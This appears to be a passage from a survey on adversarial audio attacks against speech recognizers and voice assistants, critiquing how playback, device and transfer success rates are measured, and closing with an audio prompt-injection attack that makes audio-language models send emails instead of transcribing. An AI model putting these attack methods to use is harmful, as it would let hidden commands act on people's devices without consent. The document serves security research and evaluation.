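Yakura and Sakuma ran one of the largest playback tests in this literature, and their main result is a 100% success rate. They attacked DeepSpeech with full knowledge of the model. They tried to make it transcribe each of two four-second music clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from an Owl City song, as "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", for a total of six combinations of music and phrase.

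They prepared the clips for playback using 615 measured room responses, noise, and a filter that limited the alteration to 1,000–4,000 Hz. They played the clips in a meeting room through a small JBL loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone. They also broadcast the clips by FM to a portable radio in the same room and recorded the radio with the same microphone. DeepSpeech received both sets of recordings as files, and only the exact phrase counted as a success.

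For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma tested 500 intermediate examples, which are versions of the clip that the optimizer produced before the final one. They played each version ten times, so one combination took 5,000 plays and more than 18 hours in a quiet room. All six combinations required at least 30,000 plays. They acknowledge that three phrases seem too few and give the playing time as the reason.

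As the optimizer proceeded, the alterations became stronger and the transcripts moved closer to the target. For each combination, the team reported the version with the weakest alteration that had worked in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten through the radio. The six examples therefore have a 100% success rate because they were chosen for it. The team measured how strong the alteration had to be to meet that condition, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach piece to 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the song.

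The selection may also make the examples look more reliable than they are. A clip that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays. Neighbouring versions probably had similar true success rates, and if 20 of them each worked 90% of the time, there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed. By choosing the least altered version that passed, the team favoured clips that had been lucky. The usual interval for 20 successes in 20 plays, 83% to 100%, doesn't account for this. Playing the six chosen examples another ten or twenty times would have given a fair estimate with very little extra work, but the paper reports no such test.

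The team also selected the least altered versions that had worked at least half the time by both routes. Their success rates were 60% to 90% through the loudspeaker and 50% to 100% through the radio. Yakura and Sakuma write that these versions needed much less alteration, which is true of "ok google" in the Owl City song, where the signal-to-noise ratio was 6.1 dB higher than for the 100% version. For "hello world" in the same song, the difference was only 0.4 dB. Slightly stronger alteration can apparently turn an unreliable clip into one that works 20 times in a row, although luck in the selection may explain part of this.

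The team also made clips without the room responses, keeping the filter and the added noise. DeepSpeech still recognized these clips as "hello world" after playback, but their signal-to-noise ratios were −4.2 and −3.8 dB, meaning the alteration was stronger than the music. With the room responses included, the ratios were 9.3 and 11.8 dB. The team didn't report how many plays the clips without room responses had to pass. If it was fewer than 20, the benefit of the room responses was larger than it appears.

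In the experiment, the method could produce a clip for each of the six combinations that worked very often at half a metre in that room. This does not mean the method succeeds 100% of the time, because most of the 500 versions of each clip were not meant to be final products, and the team chose the reported ones by their results.

### Replaying accidental triggers

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) studied accidental triggers, ordinary sounds that wake a smart speaker when nobody has said the wake word. They searched for triggers and measured their reliability in separate steps. For the search, they placed 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers about one metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to the speakers' indicator lights. They then played 24-hour samples of television shows, news and speech recordings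 twice each.

Whenever a light came on, the team cut out a ten-second snippet around that moment and played it ten more times. They sorted the confirmed triggers by how often they had worked: one to three times was low repeatability, four to seven medium, and eight to ten high. About 75% of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers had medium or high repeatability. Triggers for the Apple and Microsoft speakers were less repeatable.

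The results varied even though the conditions barely changed between plays. Schönherr and colleagues explain that the device divides the sound into slightly different frames each time, and that a little noise remains even in a soundproof chamber. The triggers are also probably close to the decision threshold. The wake-word detector in an Amazon Echo that the team analysed scores each sound from 0 to 1 and normally accepts anything above 0.57, so a sound that scores about 0.57 could easily pass in one play and fail in the next. An adversarial clip might also score close to the threshold if the optimizer stops improving it as soon as it works.

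The ten replays are a fairer test than Yakura and Sakuma's because the team ran them after finding the triggers, so a lucky first result could not inflate the count. However, the distribution has no category for triggers that failed in all ten replays. A sound that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten, and leaving out such sounds makes the remaining triggers look more repeatable than the full set of candidates was.

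The reported rate also depends heavily on whether a tester counts how often the light came on or how often the wake word was accepted. The light came on as soon as the device itself detected a wake word, and the manufacturer's servers then checked the sound again. Depending on the wake word, about half of the triggers also passed this second check, but for Microsoft's Cortana only 8 of 197 did.

The repeatability of accidental triggers does not predict that of attack clips, because accidental triggers are not adversarial audio. But the same method would work for attack clips, and a distribution over examples is more informative than a single average.

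### Two clips out of fifty

The 50 clips that Ettenhofer and colleagues fitted to their office had an average success rate of 8.40%, but two of them worked every time, so the average alone doesn't show how much the clips differed.

If the team played all 50 clips ten times each, as the percentage suggests, 42 of the 500 plays succeeded. The two clips that worked every time account for 20 of those successes. The other 48 clips had 22 successes in 480 plays, a rate of 4.6%. The paper doesn't give the results for each of these clips, but since none of them worked all ten times, the 22 successes must have come from at least three clips and at most 22.

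| Criterion | Result for the 50 clips |
|---|---|
| Successful plays | 8.40% |
| Clips that worked at least once | 10% to 48% |
| Clips that worked in most plays | 4% to 10% |
| Clips that worked every time | 4% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced this pattern. If every clip had worked 8.4% of the time, the probability that a given clip would succeed in all ten plays would be about 2 in 100 billion. The within-example correlation was between 0.43 and 0.88, depending on how the other 22 successes were distributed. The 500 plays therefore provided about as much information about the method as 55 to 100 independent plays would have.

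Hardly any of the clips had a success rate close to the average. An attacker who picked one at random would most likely get a clip that rarely or never worked in that office, and would have a 4% chance of getting one that worked every time. The paper does not compare the two clips that always worked with the rest, so it does not show why they did better. Possible reasons include a stronger alteration or an original recording that suited the target phrase.

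### Whether one reliable example is enough

The usual reply to low success rates is that an attacker needs only one clip that works, as *Imperio* argues. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about chatbot tests. They accept that some tests serve as an "existence proof", finding examples of a failure without trying to measure how common it is, and they do not apply their criticism of success rates to these tests.

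The reply is good if the claim is that an attack is possible. One working clip is enough to disprove a manufacturer's claim that no adversarial clip can work on its product. Ettenhofer and colleagues' two perfect clips are also unlikely to be due to luck, even in a batch of 50. If every clip had a 50% chance of working on each play, the chance that two or more would succeed in all ten plays would be about 0.1%. At least one clip was therefore probably quite reliable for that phrase, in that office and with that equipment.

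This argument, however, requires a reliable example, and one success in one play does not show that an example is reliable. The four successful combinations in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* prove that the device can be fooled, but an attacker could not count on any of them to work when needed. To claim that a reliable example exists, a tester should choose the most promising one, play it again, and count only the plays made after the choice.

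The reply also doesn't support claims about how often a method works, whether it beats another method, or how it performs in other rooms. A method that produces one excellent clip out of 50 shows that an attack is possible just as well as a method that produces one out of two, but it needs far more work for each usable clip.

The appropriate success rate for describing the threat depends on how many tries the attacker has. If a failed attempt would make people in the room suspicious, the success rate for a single play is the relevant measure. If the device is in an empty house and the attacker can play sound there for an hour, it is reasonable to measure the chance of at least one success in many plays. That chance also depends on whether the attacker repeats one clip or tries several. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' office, playing all 50 fitted clips once would almost certainly have produced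 the phrase, because two of them worked every time. Ten plays of a single clip chosen at random would have produced it at most 48% of the time.

Repeated tries also weaken claims that a device or a defence is safe. A defence that stops an attack in 24 plays out of 24 may still let it through 14% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tries ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the plays are independent.

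## Tests on phones, smart speakers and voice assistants

Most of the playback tests so far were record-and-upload tests. A live product adds more steps, including wake-word detection, a recognizer that outsiders can't inspect, and the software that carries out the command. An attack can fail at any of them.

Some of these steps may affect an adversarial clip differently from a spoken command. Smart speakers usually combine the signals from several microphones to favour sound from one direction, which alters the clip in a way that a single-microphone recording does not reproduce. The software typically detects the end of a command by waiting for the speech to stop, and a clip based on continuous music may not have a clear stop. The angle of a phone can also matter. For *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) played ten clips to Google Assistant from each of 12 directions around two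 phones. On both phones, the attack worked best from the front or the back and worse from the sides.

Success on a live device is stronger evidence than success with an uploaded recording, because the clip has passed every stage, including those the tester knows nothing about. The outcome is also closer to what an attacker wants. In the tests for *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, the assistant turned on a light after transcribing a clip as "switch on the light", although the target was "turn on light". A test that required the exact phrase would have counted this as a failure.

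Failures are harder to trace, and they may occur even when the recognizer receives the clip intact. Google's online recognizer returned no text when Guo and colleagues uploaded a file that mixed "stop" and "backward". Devices sometimes miss ordinary speech too. Slides from a talk on Devil's Whisper, published by CAE Community, a network of US colleges that teach cybersecurity, list as one challenge that a device "fails to respond even if you directly talk to it". A tester can narrow down the cause by playing an ordinary spoken command through the same loudspeaker, checking the assistant's history for what it heard, and uploading a recording made next to the device.

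### The wake word

The 2018 Google Assistant study shows how much can depend on the first stage. The team looked for nonsense phrases that the assistant would take for "Hey Google" or for one of five commands. They tested wake words and commands separately as files, using a developer version of the assistant that starts with a keystroke instead of a wake word. They stopped when they had 15 nonsense wake words and 15 nonsense commands that worked. The commands alone took around 2,000 tests.

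They then joined every wake word to every command and played the 225 combinations from an Android phone to a USB microphone. This time they used a version of the assistant that accepts sound only from a microphone and requires its wake word before a command. Four combinations worked. One turned on the light and three turned it red.

The resulting rate of 1.8% is not a carry-over rate, because the team had not tested the combinations as files and it used a different synthetic voice for the played versions than for the file tests. The playback test therefore changed the voice, the software and the delivery path at once.

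All four successful combinations began with the same nonsense wake word, "tay dooble", which was used in 15 combinations. The other 14 wake words failed in all 210 of theirs. If the successes had fallen at random among the combinations, the chance of all four sharing a wake word would be about 1 in 5,000. Most of the clips therefore probably failed at the wake word rather than the command. Even the successes with "tay dooble" were not reproducible, unlike those with files.

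An attacker may also want to keep a device from waking. *Adversarial Music* (2019) describes background music that stopped Amazon's Alexa from detecting its wake word. The team built an imitation of Alexa's detector from published details, used it to create the music, and then played the music to the real product. Such a test needs a control, because any music might drown out the wake word. When the team played ordinary guitar music at the same sound level, Alexa still responded.

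Other device tests may leave out the wake word. None of the ten commands that the *ALIF* team played to an Amazon Echo Dot includes it, so the team must have woken the device another way, but the *Devil's Whisper* slides list the wake word as part of the target.

### The same clips as recordings and on devices

*PhantomSound* and *ALIF* come closest to measuring the product's own effect, because both teams tried their clips in a record-and-upload test and on a device from the same company.

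Guo and colleagues designed their attack for a hidden loudspeaker that plays short speech-like sounds while the user is talking, for instance to change "turn right" to "turn left". For the main comparison, however, they played complete clips that already contained the spoken command. They chose five clips that had worked as files and played each five times through a small loudspeaker 50 centimetres from an iPhone 12 Pro. They uploaded the recordings to online recognizers, then repeated the test with live devices.

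The *ALIF* attack produces speech that sounds garbled to people but that recognizers transcribe as a command. The team played the clips in a bedroom, 15 centimetres from a USB microphone, an Echo Dot or a laptop running Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. They tried 14 settings of the attack, with 12 target phrases for most tests and 10 for the Echo Dot. When clips were recorded with the microphone and uploaded to a recognizer, a clip passed if one of three recordings produced the target phrase. When clips were played to the Echo Dot or Cortana, a clip passed if one of ten plays did.

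| Company | Guo and colleagues: uploaded recordings | Guo and colleagues: live device | *ALIF*: uploaded recordings | *ALIF*: live device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 19 of 25 plays | Google Home 11 of 25, Google Assistant 12 of 25 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Microsoft | 20 of 25 plays | Cortana 16 of 25 | 80 of 96 clips | Cortana 75 of 96 |
| Amazon | 20 of 25 plays | Echo 16 of 25 | 113 of 142 clips | Echo Dot 72 of 115 |

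(The *ALIF* columns add up all 14 settings and divide by the number of clips that had worked as files, on the assumption that no other clips worked when played.)

Attacks succeeded less often on the device than as uploaded recordings in all six comparisons. In *ALIF* this happened even though each clip had ten chances on the device and only three as a recording. The consistent direction is more convincing than the individual gaps, which are uncertain, especially in *PhantomSound*, where 25 plays of five clips may provide only as much evidence as about six independent plays.

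Microphone quality probably doesn't explain the gap for Google Assistant, because Guo and colleagues ran it on an iPhone and also used an iPhone for the recordings. The assistant may process the sound differently from a recording app, or it may use a different recognizer from the online service. Both teams made their clips against online recognizers, and the *ALIF* team say they assume that a company's online service and its assistant use similar recognizers. If they don't, part of the loss comes from the change of recognizer and would occur even without a loudspeaker.

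These figures also exclude clips that never worked as audio files. Guo and colleagues report that their search for a targeted clip succeeded 68% of the time. If that rate applied to Google, counting the failed searches would lower the result for Google Home from 44% to about 30%. They claim success on five commercial devices in their abstract, but the fifth appears to be IBM's online recognizer, and their comparison with other attacks lists only four devices.

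*ALIF* reports an average success rate on voice assistants of "up to 69.2%", which is the average of 80% on the Echo Dot and 58.3% on Cortana, both from the best of the 14 settings. Over all settings, the attack succeeded for 51% of the phrases on the Echo Dot and 45% on Cortana. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten plays, so a clip that works in only 7% of plays would pass about half the time.

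The distance was also very short. In a further test with seven clips that had worked as files, six worked on the Echo Dot at 15 centimetres, three at 50 centimetres and one at two metres. On Cortana, the numbers were seven, six and four. The paper's claim that the attack still succeeds more than half the time at two metres is true only of Cortana.

### Devil's Whisper and second-hand results

*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) attacked commercial devices by hiding commands in music, without access to the companies' recognizers. Its website lists Google Home, Google Assistant, Apple's Siri, Amazon Echo and Cortana as targets.

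In their comparison with other attacks, Guo and colleagues list its results as 9 out of 10 for Google Home and 10 out of 10 for Google Assistant, Cortana and Echo. For audio submitted as files, they list 10 out of 10 for the online recognizers from Google, Microsoft and IBM, but only 4 out of 10 for Amazon's. Amazon's lower result for files is surprising because a clip played to an Echo faces more obstacles. The online service and the Echo may have used different recognizers, or the two tests may have used different clips.

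The Devil's Whisper scores are not directly comparable with those for *PhantomSound*, for which Guo and colleagues counted plays. The scores out of ten for Devil's Whisper probably count target commands, each of which needed only one working clip.

Second-hand figures can also disagree. The four file results above add up to 34 out of 40, or 85%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), which introduced the Occam attack, lists Devil's Whisper at about 50% for file tests and less than 100% for physical ones. The two papers may have counted different things.

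### Phones that only recorded

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding noise. Its playback test used four smartphones only as microphones. The team then gave the recordings to recognizers as files, so this was not a test on live devices.

In file tests, SMACK succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on speech recognizers and 99.2% on speaker recognizers. Played through a JBL Pulse 2 loudspeaker in a room of about four by five metres, it succeeded in 56.8% of attempts at 50 centimetres and 30.4% at two metres. The playback results are not broken down by type of recognizer, so the drop from file tests to playback can't be calculated for either type. When the researchers used an estimated room response to prepare the clips, the success rate rose to 64.7% at 50 centimetres but did not change at two metres.

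The team also ran a control with 117 clips of ordinary speech at two metres. The speech recognizers transcribed 56.7% of them correctly, and the speaker recognizers got 64.2% right. Roughly four in ten ordinary clips failed because of the set-up, so the fragility of the attack does not fully explain the low success rate for adversarial clips at that distance.

### FakeBob and Occam in other teams' tests

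Most attack papers include a comparison in which the new attack outperforms its rivals, and the difference is particularly stark in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023). The attacker starts with a few seconds of a person's voice and uses voice conversion to produce more speech that resembles it. The attacker then trains a stand-in speaker recognizer on this speech and makes the adversarial clips against that recognizer, without testing them on the target.

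The team enrolled six synthetic voices on an Amazon Echo Plus, a Google Home Mini and an Apple HomePod. They tested the Echo on identifying an enrolled speaker while rejecting strangers, and on verifying a claimed identity. They tested the other two devices only on verification. For each task, they played 24 clips per attack from a JBL Clip 3 loudspeaker half a metre from the device. A clip succeeded if the device accepted it as the target speaker's voice, so the tests did not measure whether a device carried out a hidden command.

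According to the text, FakeBob and Occam had no success on the Echo or the Google Home. The detailed results are the same for FakeBob but show five successes for Occam on the Echo. The first column below averages the team's file tests on four open-source recognizers, using only the two tasks the team also tried on devices.

| Attack | Files, same two tasks | Echo Plus | Google Home Mini | HomePod | All devices |
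|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob | 4% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 3% |
| Occam | 7% | 5 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 10% |
| SMACK | 13% | 7 of 48 | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 15% |
| QFA2SR | 28% | 12 of 48 | 5 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 27% |
| Parrot-trained | 51% | 25 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 53% |

For every attack, the overall success rate on the devices is within four percentage points of the rate for files. FakeBob and Occam also failed almost completely in the file tests, so their near-zero results on the Echo and Google Home don't show that playback or the devices' processing destroyed the clips. The close match may be partly a coincidence, because the file and device tests used different recognizers.

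The success rates originally claimed for these attacks were far higher. FakeBob's team reported 100% success at one metre in their basic set-up, though with uploaded recordings. Occam reached 100% on the online speech recognizers of Microsoft, iFLYTEK and Tencent, according to *ALIF*. The gap may exist because Duan and colleagues configured the rival attacks badly. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than somebody else's, and small choices can affect the results. When Duan's team replaced a single component of their own attack with a simpler alternative, its average success on the devices fell from 53.1% to between 29.2% and 45.8%.

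The attackers' access to the target more likely explains most of the gap. FakeBob improves a clip by reading the target recognizer's confidence scores, typically about 5,000 times. Occam needs only the recognizer's final decision, but it has to get one about 10,000 times or more. A smart speaker provides no scores, and playing thousands of trial clips to one would be very slow, so Duan and colleagues presumably made the rival clips against other recognizers. If so, the comparison reasonably tests what these attacks can do without feedback from the target, but it doesn't contradict the original claims, which were about attacks with feedback.

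Yu and colleagues also re-ran FakeBob, in a test closer to a replication. They gave the attack the confidence scores it uses, and it succeeded 99.0% of the time when the audio was supplied as a file, so the basic setup evidently worked. After playback, the rate was 33.7% at 50 centimetres and 26.6% at one metre. The original team used a different room, loudspeaker and phone, and their own results varied with the phone.

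The playback comparison could still be unfair, because the clips that worked as files may have done so by too small a margin to survive playback. A fairer test would use the rival attack at the strength its original paper used for playback, and would try to reproduce that paper's result in a similar set-up before comparing the attacks.

Copying published figures avoids this problem, but those figures may use different definitions of success. Guo and colleagues copied the published figures for Devil's Whisper, and they acknowledge that it tends to work better on devices than their own attack. In a separate test of whether software could detect that a sound came from a loudspeaker, they played ten Devil's Whisper clips from the original team's website. Using the original clips removes any doubt about configuration, but they may no longer work if the recognizer's maker has since updated it.

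### A perfect score in 2026

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent success rate in *Hearing Without Noticing?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their attack chooses music that masks a spoken command well and shapes the alteration to attract little attention. They report 100% success over the air on Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and ByteDance's Chinese assistant Doubao. For comparison, they give 100% for KENKU, an earlier attack, and 77.78% for Occam.

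The main claim of *Hearing Without Noticing?* is about what people notice, and the tie with KENKU is consistent with that. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the played clips for harmless audio. The abstract describes this as an improvement of over 20% on existing methods.

Neither the abstract nor the conference slides give the number of clips or plays, or define a success. The 77.78% may be the seven successes in nine attempts mentioned earlier, or a multiple such as 21 in 27. With nine attempts, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as 66%. The lead over Occam would also be weak evidence of a better attack. If the two attacks were equally good and had two failures between them in nine attempts each, both failures would be Occam's 24% of the time. With 27 attempts each and six failures in total, the chance that all six would be Occam's is about 1%.

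The figure for Occam is hard to compare with the zero on the Google Home in 2023 because the tests had little in common. Duan and colleagues tried to make devices mistake one speaker for another, while Xu and colleagues tried to make assistants accept spoken commands. The two teams may also have used different versions of Occam, since the Occam paper introduced a second version, NI-Occam, for physical attacks, which makes clips without querying the target. NI-Occam appears in the 2026 slides in a discussion of how natural earlier clips sounded, so the result labelled "Occam" probably refers to that version. Duan and colleagues list Occam as needing about 10,000 queries, which fits only the original.

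The result most comparable to the 2026 figure is NI-Occam's own result on voice assistants. *ALIF* reports this as 50% on average for Echo and Cortana, and 60% for Cortana alone at 15 centimetres, which implies about 40% for Echo. Seven successes in nine attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 50%, while 21 in 27 would suggest that the attack did better in 2026. Even then, most of the assistants were different, and counting an attack as successful if it worked once in several plays could produce the same increase.

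## Whether a result holds for other recognizers and later versions

An adversarial example transfers if it succeeds on a recognizer other than the one it was made for. Many attackers would depend on transfer, because they can't inspect the recognizer inside a commercial product and have to make their clips using a substitute. "Another recognizer" can mean at least four different things, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

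| Change | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Another architecture | The task, and perhaps the training data | The design of the network and everything it has learned |
| The same architecture, retrained | The design, and often the data | The learned weights |
| A fine-tuned descendant | The design and much of what the original learned | Weights adjusted by further training on new data |
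| A silent update of a commercial service | The product's name | Anything from the word list to the whole recognizer |

A silent update may involve any of the first three changes, and an outside tester usually can't tell which.

### Why the two rates cannot be multiplied

A clip played to an unfamiliar recognizer must survive playback and also transfer to that recognizer. Suppose that 40 of 100 clips made for recognizer A still work on A after playback, and that 40 of the 100 work on recognizer B when supplied as files. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 16% will work on B after playback. This estimate is valid only if the losses are independent, the same assumption needed to combine FakeBob's separate results for phones, distances and noise. All 40 may work on B after playback if the same clips have a large margin in both tests, but it is also possible that none will if B responds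 mainly to details that the loudspeaker loses.

Even the number of clips that pass both tests would not show how many work over the air against B, because neither test involves playing a clip to B. Reverberation may affect B more or less than it affects A. Multiplying the two success rates is valid only if the second is measured on the clips that passed the first test, under the conditions of the attack. In practice, the tester has to play the clips to B and count how many succeed.

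Most of the experiments below used audio files, so they measure only transfer. Tests on smart speakers, such as those for PhantomSound and ALIF, may measure both transfer and whether the attack survives being played over the air.

### Retrained copies of one recognizer

For their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English speech. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. The team selected 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and altered them with Carlini and Wagner's method to produce 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 clips, some altered faintly and others strongly.

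None of the clips produced its target phrase on another model, and the phrase did not appear among the other models' ten most likely transcripts. The team then trained nine more models, this time also using the same seed, and again no clip transferred.

A second attack method gave the same result with far more clips. The text gives the number of clips as 250,000 and a table gives a total of 239,968, but the table's rows add up to 304,261. The printed total leaves out the row for "open the door".

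These counts overstate the independent evidence, because many of the clips are stages of the same optimization. The first experiment covers at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. But a few hundred independent failures would be enough to show that the transfer rate is below about 1%, so the finding is well supported for these attacks on DeepSpeech.

To see whether transfer was possible at all, the team tried the easiest targets they could find, which were the transcripts that the recognizer ranked second and third for the original recording. For "Mary had a little lamb", the second-ranked transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

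| Target | Transfer with a faint alteration | Transfer with a strong alteration | Target among the ten most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |

Stronger alterations transferred much more often, probably because they push a clip far enough past the decision boundary that it stays there if the boundary shifts. Some of these successes may also be errors that had little to do with the specific alteration. Models trained on the same data probably have similar second-ranked outputs, so any loud noise might cause them to make the same error. A control with random noise of equal strength would measure how often that happens.

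Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failure of attacks to transfer between same-seed models to the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training. GPUs carry out many calculations in parallel, so the order in which they add numbers can vary. Because computers round each result, a different order can change the sum slightly. Over many training steps, these small differences can lead two initially identical models to learn different decision boundaries.

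GPU randomness explains why the models differ, but not why that difference is enough to make every clip fail. Developers train image recognizers on GPUs too, and the survey notes that adversarial images transfer even between very different models. Something about speech recognizers, or about these particular clips, must make transfer harder. Training a pair of models without the GPU randomness would at least have tested whether it causes the models to differ.

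### Attacks on the shared stages

The survey contrasts these failures with signal-processing attacks, which exploit the filtering and feature extraction that come before the neural network. Those stages are similar in most recognizers, so changing the model affects these attacks less. The best-known example comes from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). The attack splits speech into components, such as individual frequencies, removes some of the weak ones and reassembles the rest. People still understand the result, but recognizers mistranscribe it.

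*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* reports that its clips caused error rates of up to 100% with fewer than 15 queries per clip, and that they also worked against recognizers the attacker had never queried. The clips remained effective after a call over a cellular network.

Kenansville's results contrast with those of the DeepSpeech experiment, but the two attacks had very different tasks. Kenansville is untargeted, while the DeepSpeech clips had to make another model transcribe a complete phrase chosen by the attacker. The distorted commands in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* are targeted and worked on several recognizers, but they were made from audio that already contained the command.

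### CommanderSong and shared ancestry

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of only one optimization attack that had transferred to another recognizer, and only "in a limited sense". This was CommanderSong, whose clips were made for Kaldi but also worked on the recognizer of iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company. They failed on DeepSpeech.

Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same pretrained Kaldi model, as it had done before. If so, the clips were tested on a model derived from their original target, and its decision boundaries might have changed very little. In their 2021 survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the success on iFlytek to the random noise that the CommanderSong method adds while it optimizes a clip, which makes the alteration more robust in general. The failure on DeepSpeech fits the first explanation better,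 but one success and one failure aren't enough to rule out either.

The evidence that attacks carry over to models derived from the attacked one is now much stronger. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four publicly available recognizers, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They made untargeted clips using only the public originals and tested them on the 12 fine-tuned models. The average word error rate, measured against what the speaker said, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The alterations were quiet, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB.

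On the original models, the same attack gave an average error rate of about 136%, which is possible because a recognizer can insert extra words. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the attack but still left the transcripts useless, and models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech remained vulnerable. These results do not show that an attack designed to produce a chosen phrase would transfer, since the clips only had to cause errors.

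Developers can also fine-tune a model to resist adversarial clips made with the original model. With the training method that Nafez and colleagues propose, the error rate on those clips fell to 27.8%. But when the attacker used the same method to train a stand-in model and made the clips with that, the error rate was between 37% and 49% in the Polish and Portuguese tests. Knowing that a product is based on a public model is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to adversarial clips.

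### Stronger alterations and later releases

Chen, Zhang and colleagues dispute the 2020 conclusion that transfer almost always fails. They think the earlier clips contained only weak traces of the target phrase and fitted one model too closely. To test this, they made clips for DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same basic attack, adding noise and a filter as Yakura and Sakuma had done for playback. They then tested the clips on two later releases and on Microsoft's speech service.

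They tried ten commands, each hidden in a two-second piece of a song, and saved 150 versions of each clip during the optimization. For five of the commands, some of the versions that worked on 0.1.0 also worked elsewhere, and the table shows how many.

| Command | Worked on 0.1.0 | Also on 0.2.0 | Also on 0.3.0 | Microsoft, programming interface | Microsoft, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 90 |
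| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 71 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 69 |

Overall, 37% of the versions transferred to each later release and 74% to Microsoft's programming interface. These averages are misleading because one command accounts for 140 of the 163 successes on version 0.2.0. Versions of the same clip also tend to succeed or fail together, so this is closer to a test of ten clips than of 439. Transfer worked for three of the ten commands on the later releases and for five of the ten on Microsoft's interface.

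The success criterion was also lenient. A clip counted as a success if the target phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the top five from Microsoft's interface. A product that acts on the top transcript would have responded to fewer clips. But the lenient criterion does not explain the disagreement with Abdullah and colleagues, who also checked the top ten and found nothing.

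The strength of the alterations is a more likely reason. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 3.85 to 12.15 dB, so the hidden command was fairly loud compared with the music. For "turn off the light", the clips failed on both later releases of the recognizer they were made for, but 87 of 92 worked on an unrelated commercial service. The optimization may have put something resembling ordinary speech into the clips, which a good recognizer can pick up even if it shares no quirks with the original. If so, both studies can be right, because one concerns alterations tailored to a single model and the other concerns commands that any recognizer can partly detect.

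In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) compared DeepSpeech with a newer recognizer based on the Transformer, a different type of neural network, and found that attacks transferred between the two only to a limited extent.

### Models that learned from similar recordings

DeepSpeech is no longer typical of speech recognizers. Many newer models first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech through self-supervised pretraining, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Developers then fine-tune them on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

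Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that self-supervised pretraining makes targeted transfer much easier. They altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings so that two pretrained models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, would transcribe each as a different sentence of similar length. They used a third model to choose which version of each clip to keep, then tested the clips on 12 other recognizers. The alterations were far quieter than those in the DeepSpeech test, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB.

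| Recognizers tested | Number | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of data | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Self-supervised pretraining on other data | 2 | 20% and 22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% |

The score is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero, so partly correct transcripts raise it. If every transcript matched four of the attacker's five words, the score would be 80% and the exact success rate zero. Olivier and colleagues call this score a "success rate", which wrongly suggests that it is comparable with the zero in the 2020 survey.

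Some of the difference could have come from the quality of the recognizers, so the team trained Wav2Vec2 models without pretraining. These had word error rates of 9% and 11% on clean speech. For comparison, the team included pretrained models fine-tuned on so little transcribed speech that they were no more accurate, with rates of 11% and 25%. Clips made on two larger pretrained models scored 37% to 43%, counted by character, on these weak pretrained models and only 7% to 11% on the models without pretraining, so the difference came from pretraining rather than accuracy.

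The models that shared these weaknesses differed in size, training method and sometimes data, which are much bigger differences than rounding on a GPU. Olivier and colleagues suggest that a targeted clip can transfer between two models only if both rely on largely the same features of the sound, and that self-supervised pretraining leads models towards the same features. If they are right, the failures of 2020 reflect how developers trained recognizers at the time, and are weak evidence that a current product is safe.

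### Commercial models with an open encoder

Developers can also reuse a trained component directly. An audio language model has an encoder, which converts sound into a numerical representation, and a language model that works from that representation. If a company publishes the encoder, or a smaller model that contains it, an attacker can get an exact copy of the part that processes the sound first.

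Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested whether attack clips made on open models also work on commercial ones. Their attack, AudioHijack, alters a recording so that a model asked to transcribe or describe it does something else, such as sending an email. They made the clips on open models from Microsoft and Mistral and submitted them to three commercial models through online interfaces. Two were hosted counterparts of the open models. The third, Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as the open Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model.

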